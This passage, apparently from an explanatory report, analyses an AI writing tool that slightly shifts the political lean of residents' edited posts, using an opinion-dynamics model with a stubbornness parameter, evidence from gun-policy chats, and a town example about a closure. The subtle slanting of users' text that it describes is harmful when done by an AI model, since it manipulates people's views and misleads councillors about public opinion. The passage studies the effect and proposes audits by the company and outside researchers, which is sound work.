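The result is also consistent with the network model, because one chat corresponds to only the model's first round. In the Mill Street example, opinions move by 0.024 in that round, and most of the shift comes later. But the example sets stubbornness, *λ*, at 0.2, which means people give 80% of the weight to what others say. If people hold on to their views as firmly as they did in the gun-policy chats, *λ* is probably much higher. With *m* at 0.9, a *λ* above about 0.47 removes the amplification. The chats are therefore some evidence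 against the larger shifts in the simulations, though they don't show much about the effect of years of small nudges from the same tool.

The lean could do harm even if nobody changed their mind. Councillors who read a thousand edited posts would think the town was keener on the closure than it is, or more sharply divided, and might vote accordingly. A shift of 0.03 is too small for a resident to detect in a single post, but the company that runs the tool could detect it by comparing a large sample of drafts with the published versions, subject by subject. It could let outside researchers make the same comparison.
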